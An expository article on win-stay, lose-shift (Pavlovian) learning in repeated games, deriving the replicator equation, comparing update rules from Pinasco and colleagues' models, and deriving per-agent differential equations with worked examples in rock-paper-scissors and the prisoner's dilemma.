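# Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlovian) learning in repeated games and the replicator equation

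## Repeated games, the Pavlov strategy and the replicator equation

Win-stay, lose-shift is a trial-and-error learning rule in which an agent repeats an action that has just succeeded and moves away from one that has just failed. Game theorists call agents Pavlovian when they follow a gradual form of the rule. These agents play the same game repeatedly, and after each match they become slightly more likely to choose the action that won and slightly less likely to choose the action that lost. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of competing types in a population change when successful types leave more offspring. Pinasco, Rodriguez Cartabia and Saintier (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Wealth Distribution*, showed that the average strategy of a population of Pavlovian agents obeys an equation close to the replicator equation. How close the two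 equations are depends on the learning rule and the game.

### Games and their matrices

In a two-player game, both players choose simultaneously from the same K actions, also called pure strategies. The entry a_lm in row l and column m of the payoff matrix A is the payoff to a player who chooses action l against an opponent who chooses action m. The game is symmetric if the same matrix gives both players' payoffs, so that the opponent receives a_ml.

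An agent need not commit to one action. A mixed strategy p = (p₁, …, p_K) is a list of probabilities, one for each action, adding up to 1. The set of all such lists is the simplex. With two actions it is a line segment, because p₂ is just 1 − p₁; with three it is a triangle, whose corners stand for agents who always play the same thing. On the edge of the simplex some action has probability 0. Against an opponent with mixed strategy q, action l earns on average

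(Aq)_l = a_l1 q₁ + a_l2 q₂ + … + a_lK q_K,

and an agent with mixed strategy p earns the average of these numbers weighted by p, which in matrix notation is pᵀAq.

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so in a symmetric game a_lm = −a_ml for every pair of actions. The payoff matrix is therefore antisymmetric (Aᵀ = −A), and its diagonal entries are zero, so two players who choose the same action draw. Pinasco and colleagues point out that considering only symmetric games loses little generality here, since assigning the two roles at random turns any zero-sum game into a symmetric one.

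The smallest example that is not trivial has two actions, of which action 1 beats action 2.

| Payoff to the row player | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is also symmetric and zero-sum, but no action in it is best.

| Payoff to the row player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
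| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The third game, the prisoner's dilemma, is symmetric but not zero-sum. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or testify (defect). Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, measures the payoffs in years taken off a sentence.

| Payoff to the row player | Cooperate | Defect |
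|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a dilemma because T > R > P > S. Defecting pays more whatever the other suspect does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > S + T. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) explains that without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

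In a zero-sum game, the sign of the payoff determines who won, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players can do well or badly at once, and the payoff matrix alone does not define which payoffs count as wins. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore needs an aspiration level in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the payoff above which an agent counts a result as a win.

A pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player could raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. In a symmetric game, a strategy p is itself called an equilibrium if the pair (p, p) is one. This holds exactly when no action earns more than p against an opponent who plays p, that is, when (Ap)_l ≤ pᵀAp for every l. All the actions to which p gives positive probability then earn the same payoff, because if one earned less, the average would fall below the best of them. In the two-action game, the only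 equilibrium is always to play action 1. In the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection, and in rock-paper-scissors it is the mixed strategy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### The replicator equation

Miękisz derives the equation by counting heads. Suppose that each individual in a very large population plays one fixed action for life. Let r_l be the number who play action l, and let p_l be their share of the total r. During a short time ε a fraction ε of the population plays against random opponents, and each of these individuals leaves behind as many copies of itself as its payoff. The new numbers are

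r_l(t + ε) = (1 − ε) r_l + ε r_l (Ap)_l,

and, adding up over all actions,

r(t + ε) = (1 − ε) r + ε r pᵀAp.

Dividing the first line by the second gives the new share. Subtract the old share and the change comes to

p_l(t + ε) − p_l(t) = ε p_l [(Ap)_l − pᵀAp] / (1 − ε + ε pᵀAp).

Divide by ε and let ε shrink to zero. The denominator tends to 1, and what remains is the replicator equation:

dp_l/dt = p_l [(Ap)_l − pᵀAp].

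The left side is the rate at which the share of action l changes. In the bracket, (Ap)_l is the action's expected payoff against a random member of the population, and pᵀAp is the population's average payoff. An action's share therefore grows when it earns more than the average, even if its own payoff is low. The factor p_l appears because only players of action l produce new players of action l, so twice as many players have twice as many offspring. An action that nobody plays therefore stays at zero.

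The derivation requires non-negative payoffs because a payoff is the number of copies an individual leaves behind. Zero-sum games can have negative payoffs, but adding a large enough constant to every entry of A makes them all non-negative. This raises (Ap)_l and pᵀAp by the same amount, so the difference in the bracket doesn't change.

In a symmetric zero-sum game the average payoff drops out altogether. Written in full, pᵀAp is the sum of p_l a_lm p_m over all pairs of actions. The term for (l, m) and the term for (m, l) contain the same two probabilities and opposite payoffs, so they cancel, and the diagonal terms are zero to begin with. Hence pᵀAp = 0 for every p, and the equation shortens to

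dp_l/dt = p_l (Ap)_l.

In the two-action game this is dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁), the logistic curve biologists use for growth towards a ceiling. In rock-paper-scissors the share of rock obeys dp_rock/dt = p_rock (p_scissors − p_paper), so rock spreads while scissors is more common than paper. In the prisoner's dilemma the average payoff term does not vanish. With the payoffs in the table and x for the share of cooperators, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 1 + 4x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x). Cooperation therefore declines from any starting share strictly between 0 and 1.

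A rest point is a p at which no share changes, which means that each action either has zero share or earns the average payoff. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because all the actions in use at an equilibrium earn the same payoff. Every rest point inside the simplex, where all actions are in use, is also a Nash equilibrium. A rest point on the edge may not be, because an unused action might earn more than the average, and the replicator equation would still keep its share at zero. For example, a population made up entirely of cooperators is at rest, although a single defector would earn more than they do. A population in which everyone plays action 2 in the two-action game, or everyone plays rock, is also at rest.

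None of these false equilibria survives a small disturbance. Suppose an unused action would earn g more than the average, and a few individuals start to play it. Their share s then obeys roughly ds/dt = gs, so it grows exponentially and moves the population away from the rest point. Stable rest points are therefore Nash equilibria, which is the main part of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Szabó and Fáth state this result in *Evolutionary games on graphs* and add that it holds for a huge class of reasonable population dynamics, not just the replicator equation. By the same reasoning, if a population starts with every action present and converges to some p, then p is a Nash equilibrium.

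The theorem does not guarantee that the shares of each strategy in a population will converge. Pinasco and colleagues note that some Nash equilibria do not attract the solutions that start near them. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes for winning and losing, the shares circle around the central equilibrium without converging to it.

### From the law of effect to Pavlov

Win-stay, lose-shift is older than evolutionary game theory. The psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes and drew his law of effect from such experiments. In its 1911 form, the law holds that an animal gradually becomes more likely to repeat a response that brought satisfaction and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort.

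In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins studied a blunter version in what came to be called the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces two machines with different, unknown chances of paying out. The rule is to stay with a machine after it pays and switch after it does not. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.4, the gambler leaves the better machine after one try in five and the worse one after three tries in five. In the long run, three quarters of the tries go to the better machine and the gambler wins 70% of the time, compared with 60% when choosing at random. For chances α and β, the improvement over random choice is (α − β)²/[2(2 − α − β)], which is never negative. Unlike a slot machine, however, an opponent in a game may also be learning and adapting to the player.

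Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah discussed win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the 1960s and called it "simpleton". David and Vivian Kraines gave it the name Pavlov in *Pavlov and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1989). Their Pavlov is a family of strategies, most of which learn slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the member with parameter n as a player who adjusts their probability of cooperating in units of 1/n after every round. The probability changes by one unit after the reward or punishment payoff and by two after the more extreme temptation or sucker's payoff, and it stays between 0 and 1.

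The encyclopedia describes the steps as changes in the probability of cooperating, which rises after R and T and falls after P and S. Dyer and Mohanaraj describe the family in the same way. Under this rule, a player who had just profited from defecting would become more likely to cooperate, which is win-shift, and at n = 1 the rule would contradict the encyclopedia's own account of that case. Both problems disappear if R and T instead raise the probability of the action just played, and P and S lower it. A player with n = 4 who currently cooperates half the time would then respond as follows.

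| Last round | Payoff | Effect on the action just played | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | R | cooperating up by 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Cooperated against a defector | S | cooperating down by 2/4 | 0 |
| Defected against a cooperator | T | defecting up by 2/4 | 0 |
| Both defected | P | defecting down by 1/4 | 3/4 |

When n = 1, a single step takes the player from certain cooperation to certain defection, or the reverse. This is the strict form that most authors now call Pavlov, in which the player keeps its last action after T or R and changes it after P or S. Any aspiration level between P and R produces it. Bournez, Chalopin and colleagues (2018), in *Asymetric Pavlovian Populations*, give the equivalent rule that a Pavlov player cooperates if and only if both players did the same thing in the previous round, and they trace the name to the almost reflex-like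 response to payoff. Kraines and Kraines (1995), in *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, still use "Pavlov" for the whole family of stochastic learners and treat win-stay, lose-switch as its "immediate learning" version.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the strict form famous with their 1993 article *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, which compared it with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. Each individual in their simulations had four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each strategy's share of the population changed every generation in proportion to its payoff, the discrete-time counterpart of the replicator equation, and occasional mutants introduced new strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90%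 of the runs had reached steady mutual cooperation after ten million generations, and strategies close to strict Pavlov dominated 91.7% of those runs.

### Inheritance and learning

In those simulations, the discrete-time replicator equation determines how many individuals carry win-stay, lose-shift, and no individual ever revises its four probabilities. In a population of Pavlovian learners, by contrast, there are no births or deaths, and every agent revises its probabilities after every decisive match. If the replicator equation describes such a population at all, it must arise from win-stay, lose-shift.

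There is no obvious reason why it should. Szabó and Fáth call the replicator equation the natural choice for biology, where payoffs directly affect reproduction, and warn that social and economic applications may need other rules. The factor p_l came from parents producing offspring, which learners don't do. Learning may supply a similar factor, though, because an agent who seldom plays an action seldom gets a result from which to learn about it. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) models two players who reinforce cooperation or defection according to the payoff it brings, and who learn slowly compared with the pace of play. Their equations contain a payoff minus an average, but that average is taken over one player's two actions, weighted by that player's probabilities, whereas the evolutionary average is taken over a population. These players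 also respond to how much they earned, while an agent who registers only a win or a loss has no such amount to compare.

The shares of types in an evolving population form a single point in the simplex, and the replicator equation describes how that point moves. In a population of a thousand learners, each learner has its own mixed strategy and therefore its own point. Different populations of learners can have the same average. For example, a mean strategy of (1/2, 1/2) could come from a thousand agents who all toss a coin, or from five hundred who always play action 1 and five hundred who always play action 2. These two populations may respond differently to the same run of wins and losses, so it is not obvious why an equation for births and deaths should describe how their average moves.

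## Choosing the update rule

How a population's average strategy changes depends on how a single match changes the strategies of the two agents who play it. Pinasco and colleagues describe this in a short algorithm. Each of the N agents has its own mixed strategy, and the step size δ is small and fixed. One match runs as follows.

1. Draw two agents at random, every agent being equally likely.
2. Let each of them draw an action from its own mixed strategy.
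3. Compare the actions. If neither beats the other, change nothing.
4. If one beats the other, move δ of probability from the losing action to the winning action in both agents' strategies. An agent with less than δ on the losing action moves all it has.

Then the next match begins. Pinasco and colleagues also tried choosing the first agent of each match in order, from 1 to N, and drawing only its opponent at random. The results were very similar.

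In symbols, suppose action l beats action m. An agent with mixed strategy p, whether it won or lost, changes to

p_l* = p_l + min(δ, p_m),  p_m* = p_m − min(δ, p_m),

and its other probabilities stay as they were. Whatever one action gains the other gives up, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Take rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.05, and list each strategy in the order rock, paper, scissors.

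| Agent | Plays | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Rock | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) |
| Loser | Scissors | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.2, 0.55) |

Both agents move 0.05 from scissors to rock. The loser moves towards the action that beat it, not towards paper, which would have beaten rock. Pinasco and colleagues call the agents myopic because they react to the last result and do not look for a best response. The update depends on which two actions met, not on who played which, so both agents would have made the same moves if the first had played scissors and the second rock.

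Win-stay, lose-shift does not specify which action a loser should shift to. With two actions there is only one alternative, but with three or more the modeller must choose one, and here it is the opponent's action. Both agents must therefore see what their opponent played, because the winner also needs to know which action to take probability from. An agent can infer the opponent's action without seeing it only in a two-action game, where a decisive match always pits action 1 against action 2. The agents need no other information, such as the payoff matrix, the opponent's mixed strategy or the results of other matches.

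When Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier turned to infinite populations in *Evolutionary Game Theory in Mixed Strategies* (2020), they changed three of these choices: the step size, what an agent must observe, and what happens at the edge of the simplex. In the table, h(p) is a factor that shrinks to zero as an agent approaches that edge.

| Choice | 2017 rule | 2020 rule | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
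| What counts as a win | Positive payoff | Positive payoff | More than the opponent got; more than an aspiration level |
| Size of the step | δ | δ × payoff × h(p) | A fixed share of the room left |
| Who learns | Both agents | Both agents | The loser only; each agent from its own payoff only |
| What an agent must see | Both actions and who won | Both actions and the payoff | Its own action and payoff |
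| An agent at the edge | Can move back inside | Cannot move | Never gets there, because a floor keeps every probability positive |

### What counts as a win

For a symmetric zero-sum game, the sign matrix H has entry H_lm equal to 1 if action l beats action m, −1 if l loses to m and 0 if they draw. For the two-action game and for rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, H is the payoff matrix. Changing the stakes changes the payoff matrix but not H.

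The 2017 model is about wealth and defines a win in terms of money. A payoff is the fraction of the loser's wealth that passes to the winner, and the agents learn only if money changes hands. Read literally, this means that neither agent learns when the loser is already bankrupt. Agents can go bankrupt when the payoff is 1, since the loser then hands over everything. Pinasco and colleagues avoid this complication in their equations by using H, which depends only on the actions.

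Outside zero-sum games, the sign of a payoff is a poor test of whether a player has won. Adding 1 to every payoff in rock-paper-scissors does not change the replicator equation, but it turns every draw into a win for both players. One remedy is to compare the two players' payoffs and count the player with the higher payoff as the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection then beats cooperation, and two players who choose the same action draw. Every decisive match pushes both players towards defection, just as it pushes them towards action 1 in the two-action game.

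The other remedy is an aspiration level, which an agent can also compute for itself. In Fort and Viola's *Self-organization in a simple model of adaptive agents playing 2×2 games*, an agent counts a payoff as a success if it is at least as large as both the average of the four payoffs in the matrix and the payoff the agent would expect against a copy of itself. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the average is 2.25, and the expected payoff against a copy ranges from 1 for a pure defector to 3 for a pure cooperator. Payoffs of 3 and 5 are therefore always successes and payoffs of 0 and 1 always failures, as in the strict Pavlov strategy. But two cooperators now both succeed, so their match contains no losing action from which to take probability, and a rule with an aspiration level has to change strategies in some other way.

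### Fixed or proportional steps

Under the 2017 rule a narrow win teaches as much as a crushing one. The 2020 rule makes the step proportional to the payoff, so that if an agent's match pits action l against action m,

p_l* = p_l + a_lm δ h(p),  p_m* = p_m − a_lm δ h(p).

A negative a_lm reverses the direction of the update. Pinasco and colleagues scale the payoffs so that none exceeds 1 in absolute value. An agent must now observe the size of the payoff as well as who won.

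The fixed step requires less of the agents, and it makes their learning speed independent of the size of the stakes. In the wealth model, Pinasco and colleagues multiply all payoffs by a number between 0 and 1 to represent cautious agents who risk only part of their money. These agents learn as fast as bold ones with a fixed step, but halving the stakes would halve their learning speed with a proportional step.

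The drawback is that agents who register only the signs of payoffs may learn the equilibrium of a different game. Suppose rock wins 1 from scissors, while paper wins only 1/2 from rock and scissors only 1/2 from paper. The equilibrium is now (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), with extra weight on paper because it beats rock and avoids the larger loss that scissors risks. The sign matrix is still that of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Against opponents who play each action a third of the time, rock would earn 1/6 per match on average, but agents with a fixed step would not shift towards it because it wins as often as it loses. The problem doesn't arise in a two-action game, since the same action wins every decisive match whatever the payoffs.

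The fixed step is compatible with the replicator equation, although nonlinear update rules can rule the equation out in models of imitation. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) analyses a population in which an individual compares its payoff with that of a model individual and may switch to the model's strategy. With two strategies, the replicator equation follows if the chance of switching is proportional to the payoff difference, but not if it is a nonlinear function of the difference, such as the S-shaped Fermi function. The two payoffs can come from separate games, and the average of a nonlinear function of their difference is not the difference between the average payoffs. A Pavlovian agent's response is also nonlinear, because it depends only on the sign of the payoff, but the agent reacts to a single entry of the payoff matrix. Taking the sign of each entry turns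 A into another payoff matrix, H, and the agents behave as if they were playing a game with payoff matrix H.

### Who learns, and from what

Both the 2017 and the 2020 rule change the strategies of both players. The loser's update matters most for actions that an agent never plays. Under the 2017 rule, an agent that always plays scissors gains some probability of playing rock the first time it loses to rock. If only winners learned, this agent would always play scissors, because it can win only against paper and has no probability on paper to move.

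In many models, agents learn only from their own payoffs. Under the Cross rule, for example, an agent reinforces only the action it played. *Equilibria analysis in social dilemma games with Skinnerian agents* (Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky, 2013) studies such a rule in a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the share x of agents who cooperate. After cooperating, an agent raises its probability of cooperating by α times its payoff C(x). After defecting, it lowers that probability by β times its payoff D(x). The rule suits a large group whose members cannot observe one another, because each agent needs to know only its own action and payoff.

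Earlier work by Miklos Szilagyi also calls these agents Pavlovian. Merlone and colleagues prefer "Skinnerian", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, because the consequences of an action determine how likely the agent is to repeat it. They add that the rule differs from Nowak and Sigmund's Pavlov. It also differs from the Pavlovian rule in Pinasco and colleagues' 2017 model. A Skinnerian agent that earns a positive payoff always strengthens the action it just took, while an agent in the 2017 model may strengthen the action its opponent took.

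### At the edge of the simplex

Subtracting δ from a probability smaller than δ would make it negative, so every rule with a fixed step needs an exception for such probabilities. The 2017 rule truncates the step. Suppose an agent at (0.03, 0.57, 0.4) plays rock against paper, again with δ = 0.05. It moves only the 0.03 it has on rock and ends at (0, 0.6, 0.4), while its opponent may still take a full step. If δ = 1/M for some whole number M and every starting probability is a multiple of δ, an agent always moves either δ or nothing, which simplifies the program.

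With two actions, truncation sets any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) uses this rule for its simulated players.

An agent on the edge of the simplex can return to the interior. For example, an agent at (0.6, 0.4, 0) never plays scissors. If it plays rock and beats scissors, it has no probability on scissors to move, so it stays where it is. If it plays paper and loses to scissors, it moves to (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), which is in the interior.

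The 2020 rule multiplies every step by

h(p) = min(p₁p₂…p_K, c),

where c is a positive constant below 1. Each agent computes h from its own mixed strategy. A product of probabilities is never larger than any one of them, so an agent can lose at most the fraction δ of the probability it has on an action. No probability can become negative, and an agent who starts inside the simplex never quite reaches the edge.

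An agent that starts at the edge, with at least one probability equal to zero, stays there because that zero makes the whole product zero. The agent at (0.6, 0.4, 0) can no longer learn anything, even about the choice between rock and paper. A population of five hundred agents who always play action 1 and five hundred who always play action 2 would never change. Under the 2017 rule, the second group would start to learn action 1 at its first defeats. In 2020, Pinasco and colleagues allow small random disturbances to the strategies, but they multiply each disturbance by a factor that is also zero at the edge, so agents there still cannot move.

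The step does not depend on the agent's position wherever the product of its probabilities is at least c, because h(p) = c there. The product of K probabilities is at most 1/K^K, which is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27, or about 0.037, for three. In rock-paper-scissors, c must therefore be below 1/27 for this region to contain more than the centre of the simplex. In the worked match, the product is 0.03 for the winner and 0.024 for the loser. With c = 0.01, both would move by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With c = 0.1, h(p) would equal the product, so the winner would move by 0.0015 and the loser by 0.0012.

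The factor h(p) is mathematically convenient. It makes the step shrink continuously to zero, whereas the truncated step falls from δ to zero within a distance δ of the edge, which becomes a jump as δ goes to zero. Continuity makes it easier to prove that the equations for an infinite population have exactly one solution. The factor is harder to defend as a description of learning. An agent who has given up one action can no longer learn about the others, which is odd and not implied by win-stay, lose-shift.

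Other models handle the edge in ways that a Pavlovian rule could borrow. In *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019), a player following "learning tit-for-tat" moves towards the opponent's last action, regardless of which player did better. If the player cooperates with probability σ and the opponent cooperates, the new probability is (1 − η)σ + η, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The step is η(1 − σ), a fixed share of the distance to 1, so the probability cannot exceed 1 and a player at σ = 0 can still move. The drawback is that the step size depends on the player's current strategy everywhere, not just near the edge.

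Another option is to keep the agents' probabilities away from 0 and 1. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), players adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their average payoff fastest, and a clipping step keeps each probability between ε and 1 − ε. A Pavlovian agent could do the same by never letting the losing action's probability fall below ε. It would then always have some chance of trying every action, but in a game with one best action it would also keep choosing worse actions a small share of the time.

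Even a simple bound on probabilities can make a model harder to analyze. Without bounds, Merlone and colleagues find that the share of cooperators in their model is steady when x αC(x) = (1 − x) βD(x), which they solve exactly for linear payoffs. But their unbounded rule can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Once they keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, they can no longer derive a solution, so they use simulation, averaging 1,000 runs for each case.

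### How large a step

The remaining choice is the step size δ. In the two-action game, every decisive match moves both players towards action 1, so under the 2017 rule an agent who starts at (1/2, 1/2) needs ten decisive matches to reach the corner with δ = 0.05, and five hundred with δ = 0.001. In rock-paper-scissors, wins and losses move agents in different directions. A short run of luck can move an agent across the simplex if δ is large, whereas a small δ spreads its learning over many matches and opponents. A differential equation describes average changes, so it suits small steps better.

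Kraines and Kraines found that learning speed also affects how well a learner does. They let Pavlov strategies with different learning rates compete in a noisy prisoner's dilemma. Slower learners could not invade an established population, and neither could much faster ones, which tended to overreact. Only learners slightly faster than the majority had an advantage. This result concerns competition between learning rates in one game and does not identify a best δ for a population in which everyone learns at the same speed.

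In the wealth model, the step size δ also affects who ends up rich. Pinasco and colleagues simulated the two-action game with 10,000 agents with equal starting wealth, setting δ to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Money stops changing hands once everyone plays action 1, because all matches are then draws. Until then, agents who started out more likely to play action 1 take money from the rest. Slower learning gives them more time to do so, which makes the final distribution of wealth less equal.

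## Deriving a differential equation for each agent

The change in an agent's action probabilities after a match depends on which actions the two players randomly draw, so the 2017 rule determines only how likely each change is. We derive a differential equation by calculating the average change in one match, then letting the steps shrink as the number of matches grows. We assume for now that every agent plays every action with probability at least δ, so no agent has to truncate a step.

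### The average change in one match

An agent plays mixed strategy p against an opponent who plays mixed strategy q. The probability p_l that the agent chooses action l can change only if exactly one of the two players chooses l. In the table, m stands for any action other than l.

| Agent plays | Opponent plays | Chance | Change in p_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | m | p_l q_m | δH_lm |
| m | l | p_m q_l | δH_lm |
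| l | l | p_l q_l | 0 |
| not l | not l | the rest | 0 |

In the first row the agent plays l itself, and p_l rises by δ if l wins and falls by δ if l loses. In the second row the opponent plays l. The agent still moves towards l if l wins and away from it if l loses, so the change is the same. Multiplying each change by its chance and adding up over all m gives the expected change in p_l:

δ[p_l (Hq)_l + q_l (Hp)_l].

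Here (Hq)_l is the chance that action l beats the opponent's action minus the chance that it loses, and (Hp)_l is the same difference against an action drawn from the agent's own strategy.

The opponent is a random member of the population. Since each term contains q only once, averaging over all possible opponents simply replaces q with their average strategy. In a large population this is almost exactly the mean strategy p̄, so the expected change per match is

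δ[p_l (Hp̄)_l + p̄_l (Hp)_l].

An agent's expected change therefore depends on the mean strategy of the others but not on how their strategies are spread around that mean. For example, the expected change is the same whether the others are a thousand agents who play each action with probability 1/2, or five hundred who always play action 1 and five hundred who always play action 2.

Pinasco and colleagues write the second term as −(pᵀH)_l p̄_l, which is equivalent because H is antisymmetric. One line of the derivation in their preprint has a misprint, in which H multiplies a single component of the opponents' strategies instead of the whole vector. Their final equations for the agents are correct.

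### What the two terms do

The first term, p_l (Hp̄)_l, covers matches in which the agent plays l, and the second, p̄_l (Hp)_l, covers matches in which the opponent plays l. Every decisive match contributes to both terms, because it changes the probability of the action the agent played and changes the probability of the action the opponent played by the opposite amount.

This is also why the probabilities still add up to 1. Over all actions, the first term sums to pᵀHp̄, the agent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The second sums to p̄ᵀHp, the same difference for the opponent, so the two cancel. For example, an agent at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in rock-paper-scissors, facing a population with mean strategy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), wins 40% of its matches and loses 32%. Its expected changes per match, in units of δ, are as follows.

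| Action | From its own play | From the opponent's play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Paper | −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Scissors | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Sum | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

The agent drifts towards rock, which does well against a population that favours scissors. With δ = 0.05, its probability of playing rock rises by an average of 0.009 per match, although a single match may move it by 0.05 in either direction.

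A replicator equation for the same agent would compare each action's payoff with the agent's own average payoff, and the rate of change of p_l would be

p_l [(Hp̄)_l − pᵀHp̄].

As in the population version, the factor p_l keeps an unused action at 0, but in the Pavlovian equation it multiplies only the first term. If p_l = 0, the second term is still positive whenever some opponents play l and l beats the agent's own actions more often than it loses to them. The agent then starts using an action it has never played, because it has seen that action win.

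The difference is large even for actions the agent already plays. In the two-action game, write p₁ for the agent's probability of playing action 1 and p̄₁ for the population's average. The expected change is

δ[p₁(1 − p̄₁) + (1 − p₁)p̄₁].

An agent at 0.2 facing a mean of 0.5 gains 0.2 × 0.5 × δ = 0.1δ per match from playing action 1 and winning, and 0.8 × 0.5 × δ = 0.4δ from playing action 2 and losing. The total is 0.5δ, four fifths of it from losing. The replicator equation would give this agent only 0.16δ, and would give an agent at 0 nothing. A Pavlovian agent at 0 also gains 0.5δ, because against a mean of 0.5 half of all matches are decisive whatever the agent plays.

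### From matches to learning time

The expected change is per match, but a differential equation describes change per unit of time. Pinasco and colleagues therefore assume that matches follow a Poisson process, with an average of one match per unit of time in the whole population. In a short interval dt, a match occurs with probability 1 − e^(−dt), which is roughly dt. Each match involves two of the N agents, so a given agent takes part with probability 2/N. Its expected change during dt is therefore (2/N)dt times the expected change per match.

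The Poisson process is convenient because the chance of a match in the next instant does not depend on how long ago the last one took place, and two matches in the same short interval are very unlikely. Kara and Martins (2023), in *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability*, also use Poisson processes to model agents who each follow one action and occasionally switch. Each agent has its own Poisson clock, and together the clocks form a single Poisson process for the population. The probability of two or more revisions in a short interval shrinks with the square of its length, so only single revisions affect the rate of change.

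Counting the population's total matches makes simulations hard to compare, because an agent in a larger population plays in fewer of them and an agent with a smaller step size learns less from each. Learning time, τ, accounts for both differences. It is the step size δ times the number of matches an agent has played, including draws. One unit of learning time is 20 matches per agent if δ = 0.05 and 1,000 if δ = 0.001. In one rock-paper-scissors simulation by Pinasco and colleagues, 10,000 agents played four million matches with δ = 0.05. Each agent played about 800 matches, so the run lasted about 40 units of learning time.

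Since opponents are drawn at random, some agents play more often than others. In that simulation, the number of matches per agent would have a standard deviation of about 28, or 1.4 units of learning time. The differential equation uses the average number of matches. For a given average learning time, the differences in learning time between agents disappear as δ goes to zero.

To find the rate of change, multiply the average jump by the number of jumps per unit of time. Darling and Norris (2008), in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains*, call this product the drift. An agent plays 1/δ matches per unit of learning time, and each changes p_l by δ[p_l (Hp̄)_l + p̄_l (Hp)_l] on average. The step size cancels, which leaves the equation for an agent in a large population:

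dp_l/dτ = p_l (Hp̄)_l + p̄_l (Hp)_l.

Each agent has one such equation for each action, and p̄ links the equations because each agent's learning changes the mean that the others face.

### Finite populations

In a small population, the average opponent differs from the average member because an agent never plays itself. The other N − 1 agents have average strategy (Np̄ − p)/(N − 1). Putting this in place of q gives

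dp_l/dτ = N/(N − 1) × [p_l (Hp̄)_l + p̄_l (Hp)_l − (2/N) p_l (Hp)_l].

The last term removes the matches an agent would play against itself if p̄ were its average opponent. The agent's own strategy makes up 1/N of p̄, so it contributes p_l (Hp)_l/N to each of the first two terms, and the last term removes both contributions. Over all actions, the last term sums to a multiple of pᵀHp, which is zero, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

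The factor N/(N − 1) does not appear in Pinasco and colleagues' version because they absorb 2δ/(N − 1) into the unit of time, whereas learning time absorbs 2δ/N. The two time scales agree in a large population, but for N = 2 theirs runs twice as fast, so we must double their right-hand side to get a rate per unit of learning time.

With 10,000 agents, the correction hardly matters because 2/N is 0.0002, but the number of equations matters more. A strategy with K actions has K − 1 independent probabilities, so 10,000 agents playing rock-paper-scissors require 20,000 linked equations. In 2020, Pinasco and colleagues gave this growth in the number of equations as a reason to treat infinite populations differently.

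### Two fixed opponents

The smallest possible population consists of two agents who always play each other. Call their strategies p and q. With N = 2 the finite-population equation reduces to

dp_l/dτ = p_l (Hq)_l + q_l (Hp)_l,

and exchanging p and q leaves the right side unchanged. The two agents therefore have the same equation and move in parallel. The rule itself already implies this: after each decisive match both agents move δ from the same losing action to the same winning action. As long as neither reaches the edge, the gap between their strategies never changes, whatever actions they draw.

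Write the strategies as m + d and m − d, where m is the midpoint and d is half the gap. The symbol ∘ stands for multiplication entry by entry, so that entry l of m∘Hm is m_l (Hm)_l. Expanding the products gives

dm/dτ = (m + d)∘H(m − d) + (m − d)∘H(m + d) = 2[m∘Hm − d∘Hd],

because the terms that contain both m and d cancel.

If the agents start with the same strategy, then d = 0 and the midpoint follows the replicator equation for the matrix H at twice the speed. Otherwise the term −2d∘Hd remains for as long as the gap does. In the two-action game, with d now the half-gap in the probability of action 1, the equation is

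dm₁/dτ = 2[m₁(1 − m₁) + d²].

Two agents who both start at 0.5 move at a rate of 0.5. Agents who start at 0.8 and 0.2 have the same midpoint but initially move at a rate of 0.68. One of them usually plays action 1 and the other action 2, so they draw less often and have more decisive matches to learn from.

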